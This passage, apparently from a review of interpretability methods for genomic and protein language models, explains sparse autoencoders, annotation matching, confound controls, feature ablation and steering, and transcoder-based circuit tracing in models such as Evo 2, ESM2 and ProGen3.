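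SAEs can enforce sparsity in several ways. Older SAEs penalize the total activation. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations at each position. BatchTopK, the variant used on Evo 2, pools a batch of $B$ positions and keeps the $kB$ largest activations. With $k = 1$ and three positions, TopK would keep one feature at each, whereas BatchTopK could keep two at a splice site, one at the next position and none at a position in a featureless stretch.

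Arc Institute and Goodfire, an interpretability company, built the best-known SAE for a DNA model, and Brixi and colleagues describe its training. The SAE takes as input the 4,096-number residual stream after layer 26 of Evo 2's 7-billion-parameter version and has 32,768 features, eight per input number. They set $k$ to 64, so on average about 0.2% of the features are active at a position. The training data were 1 billion activations, half from complete genomes of bacteria and archaea and half from gene-rich regions of 16 eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. A second term in the training objective trains dead features, those that have not been active for 10 million inputs, to predict whatever the live features fail to reconstruct.

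According to *Interpreting Evo 2*, Goodfire trained SAEs on several of the model's 32 layers, both attention and Hyena, and chose layer 26 because it had the most interesting biological features on a first inspection. This is later than the layers Goodfire usually picks in text models. It suggests that a model choosing between only four letters needs fewer layers to turn its internal representations into a prediction. Because Goodfire chose the layer for its recognisable features, the published features are a favourable sample of what the network contains.

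Researchers also choose the dictionary's size and sparsity. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* tried 31 combinations for its own SAEs on the same layer, with 2,048 to 32,768 features and $k$ from 4 to 128. Even with every setting fixed, two training runs give somewhat different dictionaries. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), dictionaries of 3,072 features were trained on the text model GPT-2 small, using BatchTopK from different random starting points. Their average similarity was 0.79, where identical dictionaries would score 1, yet they reconstructed the activations about equally well. An SAE's features are therefore one possible way of dividing up the activations, and a second SAE might split one of those features in two or merge it with a neighbour.

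### Matching a feature to an annotation

After training, each feature has a number but no label. In a text model, a person can read the passages where a feature is active and guess what they have in common. Nobody can do that by eye with raw DNA, so researchers compare the positions where the feature is active with an annotation, a map that marks which bases belong to genes, introns, binding sites and so on.

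Precision is the share of the feature's active bases that carry the annotation, and recall is the share of annotated bases on which the feature is active. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a stretch of 10,000 bases contains 1,000 coding bases. A feature is active on 800 bases, of which 600 are coding. Its precision is 600/800 = 0.75, its recall is 600/1,000 = 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. A feature active on every base would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.1, so its F1 would be 0.18.

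The same number can mean much less for a common annotation. If introns cover 90% of the test sequence, a feature that is active on every base has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95, even though it does not distinguish introns from other sequence. An F1 score is only informative when compared with the score of such a trivial detector.

The results also depend on what counts as a hit. For the feature that marks exon starts, Brixi and colleagues counted the first 25 bases of each exon as correct, because that is roughly where the feature tends to be active. For the end of an exon, they counted a single base. Both choices are reasonable, but the first adjusts the target to match the feature being tested.

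With 32,768 candidates, a search will also turn up some good matches by luck. Brixi and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing features on one set of sequences and scoring several of them on another. They call the search contrastive: it looks for features that are more active where a concept is present than where it is absent. For exons and introns, they took 50 exon-rich segments from human chromosome 1 and gave each feature the score

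$$\sum_i f_i\,(4m_i - 3),$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's activation at base $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 inside the annotation and 0 outside it. Activation inside counts once, and activation outside counts three times against the feature. The researchers then inspected the features that most often came in the top 20, chose one for each annotation, and computed precision, recall and F1 on 1,000 human genes.

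### Viruses, reading frames and exons in Evo 2

Brixi and colleagues studied feature 19746 most closely. It responds to prophages (viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA). They found it by comparing prophages with the surrounding bacterial DNA in 100 genomes. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the feature is active on annotated prophages, including a decayed one, and on part of a CRISPR array.

A CRISPR array is a bacterium's record of past infections. It consists of short fragments of viral DNA, called spacers, separated by copies of one repeat sequence. The feature's activity on the spacers has two possible explanations. The model might have memorised the viral sequences, or it might recognise the layout of the array and treat whatever lies between the repeats as viral. To separate them, the researchers changed the array in three ways:

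| Change to the array | Activity of the prophage feature |
|---|---|
| Every spacer scrambled | unchanged |
| All repeats replaced by one and the same scrambled sequence | missing on the first two spacers |
| Each repeat replaced by a different scrambled sequence | normal pattern gone |

The first row rules out memorised spacers as the cause. The second and third suggest that repetition matters more than which sequence repeats. Evo 2 reads from left to right, so it cannot identify an unfamiliar sequence as a repeat until it occurs again, which would explain why the feature misses only the first spacers. The feature is also active after the last repeat, where there is no spacer but the model has not yet read any sequence that shows the array has ended.

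*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an outside group, tested the feature as a prophage detector on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes the feature was active on prophages and little else, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. After smoothing and filtering, it scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's full activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, a conventional detection tool, beat both by at least 0.11. So this one feature holds most of the information the classifier extracted, but the label "prophage" fits it less well outside the examples Arc and Goodfire showed.

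Brixi and colleagues also found the feature active on regions that geNomad had not marked as viral but that contain genes typical of prophages. These could be undiscovered prophages. But in *LAMBDA*, Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 unannotated regions flagged by various DNA models and judged only 22 to be likely prophages. Many of the others looked like different kinds of mobile DNA.

For human genes, the team trained a second SAE on eukaryotic DNA alone and looked for features that respond to damaging mutations. They listed the 20 features that changed most after each type of mutation, kept those on the lists for both frameshifts and premature stop codons, and removed any that also responded to milder changes. Three features remained, and the team studied one of them, number 24278, which becomes active just after a frameshift or premature stop. They counted any activity in the next 100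 bases as a hit.

It is unclear whether the feature responds to the frameshift itself or to the stop codon that soon follows. In a shifted reading frame, roughly 3 in 64 codons are stops by chance, so one appears after about 64 bases on average, and a 100-base window would usually include both the frameshift and a stop codon. Testing the feature on a frameshift designed to produce no stop codon would distinguish the two explanations.

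Four features from the mixed SAE follow the structure of human genes. One is active on coding sequence, including that of bacteria, and one on introns. A third is active on the first bases of an exon after an intron, and a fourth, number 25666, on an exon's last base. Evo 2 processes that last base before it reaches the GT that opens the intron, so the fourth feature must reflect a prediction, based on the preceding sequence, that the exon ends there.

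To test whether these features generalize, the researchers applied them to one gene, *PDK3*, in the genome of the woolly mammoth, which was not in Evo 2's training data. The features followed the gene's exons and introns. But the genome of the African elephant, a close living relative, was in the training data, and the researchers took the mammoth's exon positions from the elephant's. The result shows that the features tolerate small differences between related genomes, but it gives little evidence about how they perform on unfamiliar ones.

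Other features match structures in the encoded protein. Brixi and colleagues correlated every feature with the helices and sheets that AlphaFold predicted for *E. coli* proteins, and selected the feature that best matched each. They also found features active on short patterns near human genes, and these patterns resemble known transcription factor binding sites. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* lets anyone browse features with known bacterial meanings across about 100 genomes.

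*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) goes beyond these selected examples by evaluating features more systematically, against a benchmark of human annotations. SAE features from Evo 2 were more interpretable than its raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations, and F1 exceeded 0.7 in 26 of those 42. The SAE gave no advantage in the other 13. Intermediate layers gave the best results, and training the SAE on several species and on longer sequences improved the recovery of human annotations.

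### Features in smaller and older models

SAEs have produced recognisable features in every type of DNA model researchers have tried. Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the third layer of a small HyenaDNA model and compared the features with transcription factor binding sites on human chromosome 14. Some features matched a binding motif and others a single base. Precision was fairly high but recall varied, so a feature was usually right when it was active but could miss many sites.

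One of their features is active wherever the sequence has a C. The match is clean, but the model receives the letter C as input, so finding it again in the third layer doesn't show that the model has learned anything. A match to a motif is more interesting, and a match to something that depends on distant sequence, such as an open exon, is even more interesting.

*Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* (2025) applied TopK SAEs to Borzoi, which predicts laboratory measurements, and found features for the motifs of proteins that bind DNA or RNA, and for transposable elements, sequences that have copied themselves around the genome. The SAEs covered Borzoi's early convolutional layers, which read short windows of sequence, so one would expect to find short motifs there. Later layers determine how Borzoi combines motifs into a prediction of gene activity.

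Two studies of Nucleotide Transformer reached different conclusions about how far the feature labels can be trusted. *Decode-gLM* (2025) found features for more than 100 annotations across layers and model sizes. One feature responded to a cytomegalovirus enhancer (a stretch of DNA that boosts gene activity), although the training data were supposed to exclude viruses. The researchers investigated and found viral sequence contaminating the reference databases. This is good evidence that the feature responded to the viral sequence itself and not to something loosely correlated with it, since nobody was looking for this error in the training data.

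*Hidden State Genomics* (2026) trained SAEs on all 24 layers of the 500-million-parameter version and compared the features with maps of regulatory DNA. The labels obtained by correlation were inconsistent across layers. The paper concludes that the model represents fine details of local sequence better than the distributed logic by which many DNA elements jointly control a gene. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library that includes an SAE module for DNA models, describes the module as a first step, not a validated tool for discovery.

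### GC content, repeats and species

A feature can match an annotation without representing it, because annotations often correlate with simpler properties of the sequence. The most common such property is GC content, the share of bases that are G or C. Suppose a protein binds a GC-rich motif, and a feature is active on any stretch made mostly of G and C. The feature might respond to 60% of the binding sites and 10% of randomly chosen human sequences, a sixfold enrichment that makes it look like a detector for the protein. But if the comparison uses unbound sequences with the same GC content as the binding sites, the feature responds to 60% of both, and there is no enrichment.

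Repeats cause a similar problem. Transposable elements have left thousands of near-identical copies of themselves in the human genome, and some contain a sequence that resembles a binding motif. A feature that responds to the element will then be active on many copies of the motif, but not on the same motif outside the element.

Ali (2026), in *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, trained TopK SAEs on Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2 and compared thousands of features with position weight matrices, which are tables of how strongly a protein prefers each base at each position of its motif. Because of GC content and repeats, this comparison produced hundreds of spurious transcription-factor features. Ali therefore used controls with matched composition and distinguished sites where the protein binds from sites that only contain its motif.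 The earlier motif matches in HyenaDNA, Borzoi and Evo 2 rest largely on comparing sequence patterns or positions with known motifs, so some may not pass this stricter test.

Another control is to shuffle a sequence's bases, which destroys their order but keeps the GC content. When Lindsey and colleagues shuffled their viral and bacterial sequences, the scores of classifiers built on the DNA models fell to between 0 and 0.13. GC content therefore explains little of how those classifiers tell viruses from bacteria. The researchers did not test the prophage feature itself, and shuffling single bases also destroys short patterns that could be confounds.

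A third control uses a network with random weights. Even an untrained network preserves much of the information in its input, and a classifier or an SAE can detect it, so a feature that also appears in the untrained network is not evidence of what the model learned in training. In the same benchmark, a classifier on Nucleotide Transformer's activations separated viral from bacterial DNA with a score of 0.951 using the trained model and 0.583 using the untrained one. *Decode-gLM* included this comparison and concluded that the model had learned its features during training.

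Species identity is harder to control for, because it affects almost everything else. In a small study, *Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* (2026), CAIRN Institute ran 1,500 snippets of 200 bases, from three plants and two mammals, through Evo 2 and the layer-26 SAE, and trained simple classifiers on the features. The classifiers perfectly separated plant promoters (the DNA just before a gene) from animal ones. Roughly 4,900 to 6,300 of the 32,768 features differed strongly between a plant and an animal. The classifiers distinguished promoters from the genes themselves well in thale cress (AUROC 0.889), but barely in humans (0.545) and no better than chance in mice (0.500). The features also did not indicate whether a regulator switches a gene on or off.

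The poor results in mammals may partly reflect missing context, because the snippets were only 200 bases long and the model needed at least 4,000 bases to recognise the ciliate genetic code. If thousands of features differ between a plant and an animal, any annotation more common in one of them will match many features by accident. A fair comparison therefore has to stay within one species or balance the species between sequences with and without the annotation.

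### The tree of life is not a list

Species identity is also useful for the model to represent, because it helps predict an organism's codons, stop signals and typical repeats. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) shows that the model represents both individual species and how closely they are related.

Goodfire sampled random 4,000-base regions from more than 2,400 bacterial species and averaged Evo 2's activations at layer 24 over the second half of each region. The random sampling matters. If the regions had contained the same genes in every species, similar DNA would have produced similar activations whatever the model knew about ancestry. The result was one vector per species. The angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$,

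$$\theta(u, v) = \arccos \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

gives a distance between neighbours. For species further apart, Goodfire linked each vector to its 27 nearest neighbours and added up the angles along the shortest path. These path lengths grew roughly in line with evolutionary distance, measured by mutations in 120 shared genes. They failed mainly for one order of bacteria with unusually reduced genomes. The species vectors therefore appear to lie on a curved surface on which nearby points are close relatives.

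Much of this structure is nearly flat. Goodfire trained a linear projection to 10 dimensions in which the angles between vectors track evolutionary distance directly. The correlation was 0.98 on the training species and about 0.9 on branches of the tree left out of training. The 10 dimensions account for about 70% of the variation between species vectors.

An SAE has trouble representing such a surface. In some text models, the months of the year lie around a circle. An SAE might give each month its own feature, but the resulting list would not show that December is next to January. More is lost with thousands of species, because the SAE may divide the surface into many patches, such as "gut bacteria" and "soil bacteria", and leave out the distances between them. If later layers use a species' position on the surface, an explanation in terms of separate features will be long and will miss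 the simple rule those layers apply. Goodfire concludes that SAEs do not capture such structures well.

Goodfire could predict a species' position in the 10 dimensions, with a correlation of about 0.9, using only the genome-wide frequencies of combinations of up to four bases. Evo 2 may therefore infer the species largely from its DNA composition. Researchers looking for a binding-site feature would treat composition as a confound to remove, but it could be the first step in how the model chooses a genetic code.

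### Removing a feature and adding one

Even a well-controlled match shows only that the information is there. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers intervene on the feature. Ablation subtracts its contribution from the activation vector,

$$x' = x - f_j d_j,$$

and lets the later layers compute from $x'$. If the prediction stays the same, the feature was either irrelevant or backed up by other features. Subtracting one term is better than replacing $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction, because the reconstruction also loses everything the SAE failed to capture, and that loss could change the prediction by itself.

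Ali ran this test on candidate features for three transcription factors, CTCF, GATA1 and REST, removing one feature's direction at a time during a forward pass and measuring how far the model's predicted probabilities shifted. Two models and three proteins gave six conditions with 15 features each, and between 7 and 14 features passed in each condition. The same procedure showed no effect with scrambled binding labels or with randomly selected features. The random features are an important control because removing any direction might disturb the output.

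This is the strongest evidence so far that DNA language models use features related to protein binding. It covers 15 candidates per condition, out of thousands of features, in two models that use attention to predict hidden tokens. Evo 2 works differently. Brixi and colleagues tested its features by changing the input DNA, not by removing the features from the network.

Ali also concludes that some of the features represent binding in a particular cell type, not just the motif. This conclusion needs care because the models receive only DNA, which is the same in nearly all of a person's cells. The models can therefore distinguish bound from unbound copies of a motif only by the surrounding sequence, such as the motifs of partner proteins. The features may represent this surrounding sequence, which happens to predict binding in the cell type Ali chose.

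*Hidden State Genomics* also intervened on features, in a study of where the chemotherapy drug cisplatin binds to DNA, and used a separate classifier to predict binding. Some features that count against binding could eliminate the predictive signal, while those associated with binding shifted the prediction gradually and in combination with each other. Testing one feature at a time would underestimate the effect of features that act cumulatively. Because the predictions came from a separate classifier, the experiment gives more direct evidence of what can be read from the features than of how Nucleotide Transformer uses them.

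Steering does the opposite, adding a multiple of the feature's direction, $x' = x + c\,d_j$, to push the model's output towards the concept. *Decode-gLM* used a feature for antibiotic resistance to steer Nucleotide Transformer towards A1408G, a known mutation in a ribosomal gene that makes bacteria resistant to aminoglycoside antibiotics. This result can be checked because the model had to favour a particular base at a particular position, but it covers only one mutation. Goodfire reported only early signs of success in steering Evo 2 towards new protein structures, and found it considerably harder to steer than a text model.

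Research outside genomics suggests that a feature's label may not predict its effect on the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, describe clearly labeled features whose effects are weak or unexpected. Steering with a feature can even push the output away from the labeled concept. The label describes the inputs that activate the feature, while the effect depends on what later layers do with the feature's direction. The exon-end feature in Evo 2, for instance, would have the same F1 score whether it raised the probability of a GT or only kept track of the gene's structure for use much later.

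### Why one layer of features is not a circuit

If ablating that exon-end feature lowered the probability of the GT, this would establish one link, from layer 26 to the output, but it would not show how the first 26 layers identified that the exon was about to end. The model could activate the same feature at the same base either by combining a motif with the gene's structure or by matching a conserved sequence.

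The experiment with scrambled CRISPR arrays has the same limitation. It changed the DNA and recorded a single feature, so it shows which aspects of the input matter, but not which heads or Hyena layers detect the repeats or how they pass the signal on to the spacers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a review of SAEs in biology, nevertheless presents the prophage feature as an example of circuit discovery. The same review calls systematic methods for finding circuits in biological models nascent.

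Training an SAE on every layer would find more features but would not show how they connect. Separately trained SAEs share no dictionary entries, so feature 500 at one layer has no particular relation to feature 500 at the next. A property that persists through ten layers may appear as ten unrelated features, or split into two halfway through. Each SAE also learns only to reconstruct a vector, so it does not describe how the network computes one vector from another. Transcoders are meant to address this by imitating a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.

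## How are features connected into a circuit?

A transcoder is a sparse network that receives the same input as one MLP and learns to produce the same output. Its equations are almost those of an SAE:

$$f = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_d f + b_d.$$

A transcoder differs from a sparse autoencoder only in its training target, which is the MLP's output instead of $x$. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_e$), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_d$), which it adds to the residual stream when active.

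### From features to connections

Suppose researchers train one SAE before an MLP and another after it, and want to know how a feature in the first affects a feature in the second. The effect passes through thousands of neurons, each of which responds nonlinearly to all the active features together, so the two SAEs don't provide a fixed strength for the connection. Researchers can remove the first feature and measure the change in the second, but the result may differ on another input, where other features are active.

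A transcoder feature takes the place of the MLP's neurons, so it already covers the nonlinear step. Between its output and a later transcoder feature at the same position lies the residual stream, where contributions simply add up. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is therefore

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, (d_s \cdot e_t),$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ its decoder vector and $e_t$ the target's encoder vector. The activation changes with the input, but the dot product is fixed once training ends. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used this product to trace circuits in text models, working backwards from a feature and repeatedly extending the paths that contributed most to it.

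Suppose the residual stream in the invented splice site example has only three numbers. An early feature responds to the GT and its neighbours. Its activation is 2.0 and its decoder vector is (0.6, −0.2, 0.4). A later feature, "exon ends here", has the encoder vector (1.0, 0.5, 0.5). The dot product of the two vectors is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the GT feature contributes 2.0 × 0.7 = 1.4 to the later feature's input.

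Contributions from other positions arrive through attention heads, so they also depend on the attention weight $\alpha$ and the head's matrix $W$. Each contribution is $a_s \, \alpha \, (W d_s \cdot e_t)$. If a feature for the start of the exon, 120 bases earlier, has an activation of 3.0, the head's weight on that position is 0.8 and the dot product is 0.5, the contribution is 1.2. The total is then 2.6. If the "exon ends here" feature becomes active only above 2.0, neither contribution is enough alone. In the variant without the GT, the total falls to 1.2 and the feature stays inactive.

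The dot products are fixed, so one could try to read a model's whole circuitry from them without any input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried this on a text model in *Circuit Tracing* and found that many of the strongest connections made no sense. Millions of features share one residual stream, so some pairs have large dot products even though the two features are never active together. A feature for bacterial promoters and one for human splice sites could be such a pair. Weighting each connection by how strongly its two features are active together makes more of the connections interpretable, but the ranking then depends heavily on these coactivation statistics. Most tracing therefore starts from a single input.

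### Features that write to several layers

Per-layer transcoders, with a separate one for each MLP, can still represent a lasting property as a chain of near-identical features. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduces this repetition by letting each feature write to its own layer and every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ then adds up contributions from all layers so far:

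$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_d^{\ell' \to \ell} f^{\ell'}.$$

A single feature for "exon is open" could contribute to ten MLP outputs, so the graph would contain one node instead of ten. To calculate an edge, researchers sum the decoder vectors for the layers between the source and the target, then take the dot product.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer text model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When its largest CLT replaced its MLPs, the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, more than per-layer transcoders achieved. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions.

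Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a transcoder computes an output the way the model does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that a transcoder may predict an MLP's output through shortcuts or memorised patterns that the model does not use. A CLT can also bypass an intermediate step that the model takes, because its features can write directly to late layers.

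### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how active features contribute to one another and to the output on one input. The procedure of Ameisen and colleagues has seven steps:

1. Run the original model on the sequence, then replace its MLPs with the transcoders.
2. Freeze the attention weights at their values from the original run. Freeze the denominators that the model uses to rescale its vectors too.
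3. Add an error node wherever a transcoder misses part of an MLP's output. If the MLP gives (1.0, 0.4) and the transcoder gives (0.8, 0.5), the error node supplies the missing (0.2, −0.1).
4. Compute the edges between the input tokens, active features, error nodes and outputs.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little direct or indirect influence on the output.
6. Group features that play the same role on this input.
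7. Suppress a group in the original model and check whether the later groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

After the third step, the altered network gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for the given input, because the errors are specific to it. The match is also guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph does not explain whatever part of a splice prediction flows through them.

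The freezing in the second step makes everything between two features linear, so one backward pass from a target node gives the edges from all earlier nodes. Within the frozen network, these gradients give exact effects on a feature's input before its activation threshold is applied. Attribution patching also uses gradients, but only to approximate the effect of a large change.

Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically removed 90% of the nodes and lost 20% of the explained behaviour, which left hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. In one prompt, they also grouped three features that responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts, because all that mattered there was that the word starts with D. A DNA graph might similarly have several features for slightly different versions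 of a splice motif.

The researchers grouped features by hand, and no automated method they tried could fully replace their judgement. A group can therefore reflect what the researcher expects to find, which makes the last step important.

A graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 illustrates that step. It had one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. Only the last digit changed, as expected if the paths are separate. The new digit matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but this may be a coincidence. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

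### What frozen attention leaves out

In the splice example, the graph would show that a head brought the exon-start signal to the GT, but not why the head attended to a position 120 bases away. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention frozen during their interventions, so those tests could not reveal why a head attended where it did. Freezing also makes each graph specific to its input, because attention weights differ from prompt to prompt, as *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, notes. In a network of MLPs alone, the dot products would be the same for every input.

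The graph can miss a whole mechanism because it omits how attention patterns are computed. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns by pairs of features and add this information to attribution graphs. The calculation is possible because an attention score is the dot product of a query $q_i$ and a key $k_j$. Leaving out constants and scaling, and writing each residual stream as a sum of features, the score becomes

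$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{s,t} a_s a_t \, (W_Q d_s) \cdot (W_K d_t).$$

Each term in the attention score pairs one feature $s$ at the receiving position with one feature $t$ at the sending position. If the GT feature has an activation of 2.0, the exon-start feature has an activation of 3.0, and their dot product is 0.5, this pair adds 3.0 to the score. That multiplies the weight on the exon start by about 20 relative to every other position. The graph could then show that the head attends there because it matches a GT with an exon start.

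The number of terms is a drawback, since with 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 terms for each pair of positions. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for a few interpretable subspaces in which queries and keys match, which could shorten the description.

Other tools are for studying what an attention head does with the information it moves. Multitoken transcoders, described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, can model an attention layer across a whole context. Each of their features uses a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, so those patterns still need explaining. HeadVis, a visualisation tool on the same site, compares what a head does on general text and on narrow datasets, where its behaviour can look quite different.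 All of these methods come from work on text models.

### Circuits in protein models

Two studies by overlapping teams at Georgia Tech apply CLTs to protein models. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProtoMech and applied it to ESM2-8M, the six-layer model that Jedryszek and Crook used to study how proteins start. *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* (Tsui, Deinzer and colleagues, 2026) extended the method, renamed ProGenMech, to ProGen3. ProGen3 generates amino acids from left to right, much as Evo 2 predicts bases, and can also fill gaps. The version studied has ten layers and 112 million parameters.

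Each team trained its CLT on 5 million protein sequences and, for comparison, trained per-layer transcoders with the same settings. To find a circuit, they ranked the features by a gradient-based score and added them in small batches until the circuit met a target. The results in the table are averages.

| Model and task | Original model | CLT, all features | Per-layer, all features | CLT circuit | Per-layer circuit |
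|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2, protein family (F1) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| ESM2, effect of mutations (rank correlation) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| ProGen3, effect of mutations (rank correlation) | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| ProGen3, continuing a protein (loss, lower is better) | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.57 | 2.54 | 2.59 |
| ProGen3, filling a gap (loss, lower is better) | 2.91 | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.89 | 2.88 |

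The circuits are small. In ESM2, circuits for protein families contain about 150 features and those for mutations 167, both less than 1% of the dictionary. In ProGen3, circuits for continuing a protein average 719 features, less than 2% of the dictionary, and those for mutations average 256, or 0.6%.

The CLT has a large advantage over per-layer transcoders only on protein families. When ProGen3 continues a protein, the two circuits differ by 0.05 in loss, while the loss varies between sequences with a standard deviation of about 0.4. When ProGen3 fills gaps, the CLT has no advantage. The ProGen3 team suggests that the small model fills gaps too poorly for the comparison to be informative, and expects larger versions to show a benefit.

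For the task of continuing a protein, the team converts the loss into a recovery of 58% ($e^{2.00-2.54} = 0.58$). The original ProGen3 computes this loss by scoring the amino acids that the circuit generates, so the measure shows how probable the sequences are under ProGen3. A circuit could do well on it without choosing the same amino acids as ProGen3. The ESM2 circuits had to reproduce the output of separate classifiers trained on the last MLP, so they explain the information those classifiers can extract from the model, not the amino acids it predicts.

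Both teams also fixed the attention heads' outputs at their values from the original model. This is a stronger intervention than freezing the attention weights, because the outputs already include the results of the original model's earlier MLPs. A late feature can therefore become active at the right place even if the circuit lacks the early features that should activate it. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers let the attention outputs depend on the reconstruction. The recovery figures are therefore better evidence for the choice of features than for the connections between them.

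ProtoMech circuits sometimes score higher than the full model. On protein families where ESM2 scored below 0.5, ESM2 averaged 0.39 and the circuits averaged 0.43. The team attributes this to the removal of noise. However, a circuit that avoids some of ESM2's mistakes is a less faithful copy for someone who wants to explain them.

The graphs resemble known biology. Protein kinases, a large family of enzymes, share a short pattern called the HRD motif. In ProGen3's graph for predicting the motif's final amino acid, D, features for arginine (the R) in the first two layers feed a layer-5 feature for the surrounding loop. That feature feeds a layer-7 feature for the motif and its partners, and a layer-8 feature for the final D contributes most to the prediction. ESM2's kinase graph also runs from arginine in the first layer to the HRD motif in the third. These paths are plausible, but showing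 that the models depend on them would require suppressing the arginine features and checking whether the later features change.

The same study comes closest to a circuit for a genetic variant. It compares graphs for GRB2, a human signalling protein, with and without single mutations. One mutation known to improve the protein raised the contribution of a last-layer feature for binding and stability by more than 58%. A harmful mutation at a binding site lowered the contribution of a binding-site feature by about 57%. These are two chosen examples from a well-annotated protein, and ProGen3's average correlation with measured effects is only 0.29. The graphs show how ProGen3 arrives at two scores that agree with experiment, but they don't show how it handles typical mutations.

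Interventions on circuit features gave mixed results. In ESM2, raising the features' activations produced mutated proteins with higher predicted fitness than random mutations did, and ProtoMech beat per-layer circuits in 71% of comparisons. The fitness scores came from a separately trained network, not from laboratory measurements. The same kind of steering failed in ProGen3, where the likelihoods of the steered sequences were indistinguishable from those of ordinary ones.

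### A cell described as a sentence

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) traces a circuit in cell2sentence (C2S), a language model fine-tuned on single-cell data. C2S takes a list of gene names, ordered by how active each gene is in the cell, and doesn't receive their DNA sequences.

The team trained a transcoder with 8,192 features for each MLP of a 410-million-parameter version, using data from human hearts. Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders raised the model's loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the MLPs raised it to 12.67. By this measure, the transcoders recover 79% of what the MLPs contribute. The remaining rise of 2.15 is still large, and typically makes the correct token about nine times less probable.

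Only 7 of 20 randomly chosen features in layer 12 corresponded to a particular gene or gene family. Many of the others responded to fragments of names, such as the "NN" in TNNI3 and TNNC1, because the underlying text model's tokenizer splits gene names into pieces without biological meaning.

The researchers then traced one cell that C2S had correctly labelled as an endothelial cell, the type that lines blood vessels. They started from a strongly active feature in the last layer and found that VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, three genes associated with such cells, contributed to it. The full circuit was large, and many of its features were hard to interpret or responded to the wording of the prompt. Hosokawa and colleagues do not report intervening on the circuit. A list of the most influential input genes might well have included the same three, so the example does not yet show what the connections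 add to such a list.

### Tracing by ablation in Geneformer and scGPT

Researchers can also find connections between SAE features without a transcoder, by removing one feature and measuring how every later feature changes. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applies this method to Geneformer and scGPT, which are trained on gene activity in millions of single cells. Geneformer receives a ranked list of genes, and scGPT receives genes with their activity levels. Neither reads DNA sequence, so a "DNA repair" feature responds to genes involved in repairing DNA, not to a pattern of bases.

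Kendiukhov ablated 30 well-annotated features at each of several layers, for 200 cells at a time, and measured how all features in later layers changed. The effect size $d$ is the average change divided by a measure of its spread. An edge from an ablated feature to a later one counted as significant if $|d|$ exceeded 0.5 and the change had the same sign in more than 70% of cells. Four combinations of model, SAE and cell type gave 96,892 edges from 80,191 forward passes, which took 14.8 hours on Apple computers.

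Between 65% and 89% of the edges were negative, depending on the combination. Kendiukhov calls these edges inhibitory, but a negative sign here means that the target weakens when the source is removed, so the source normally supports the target.

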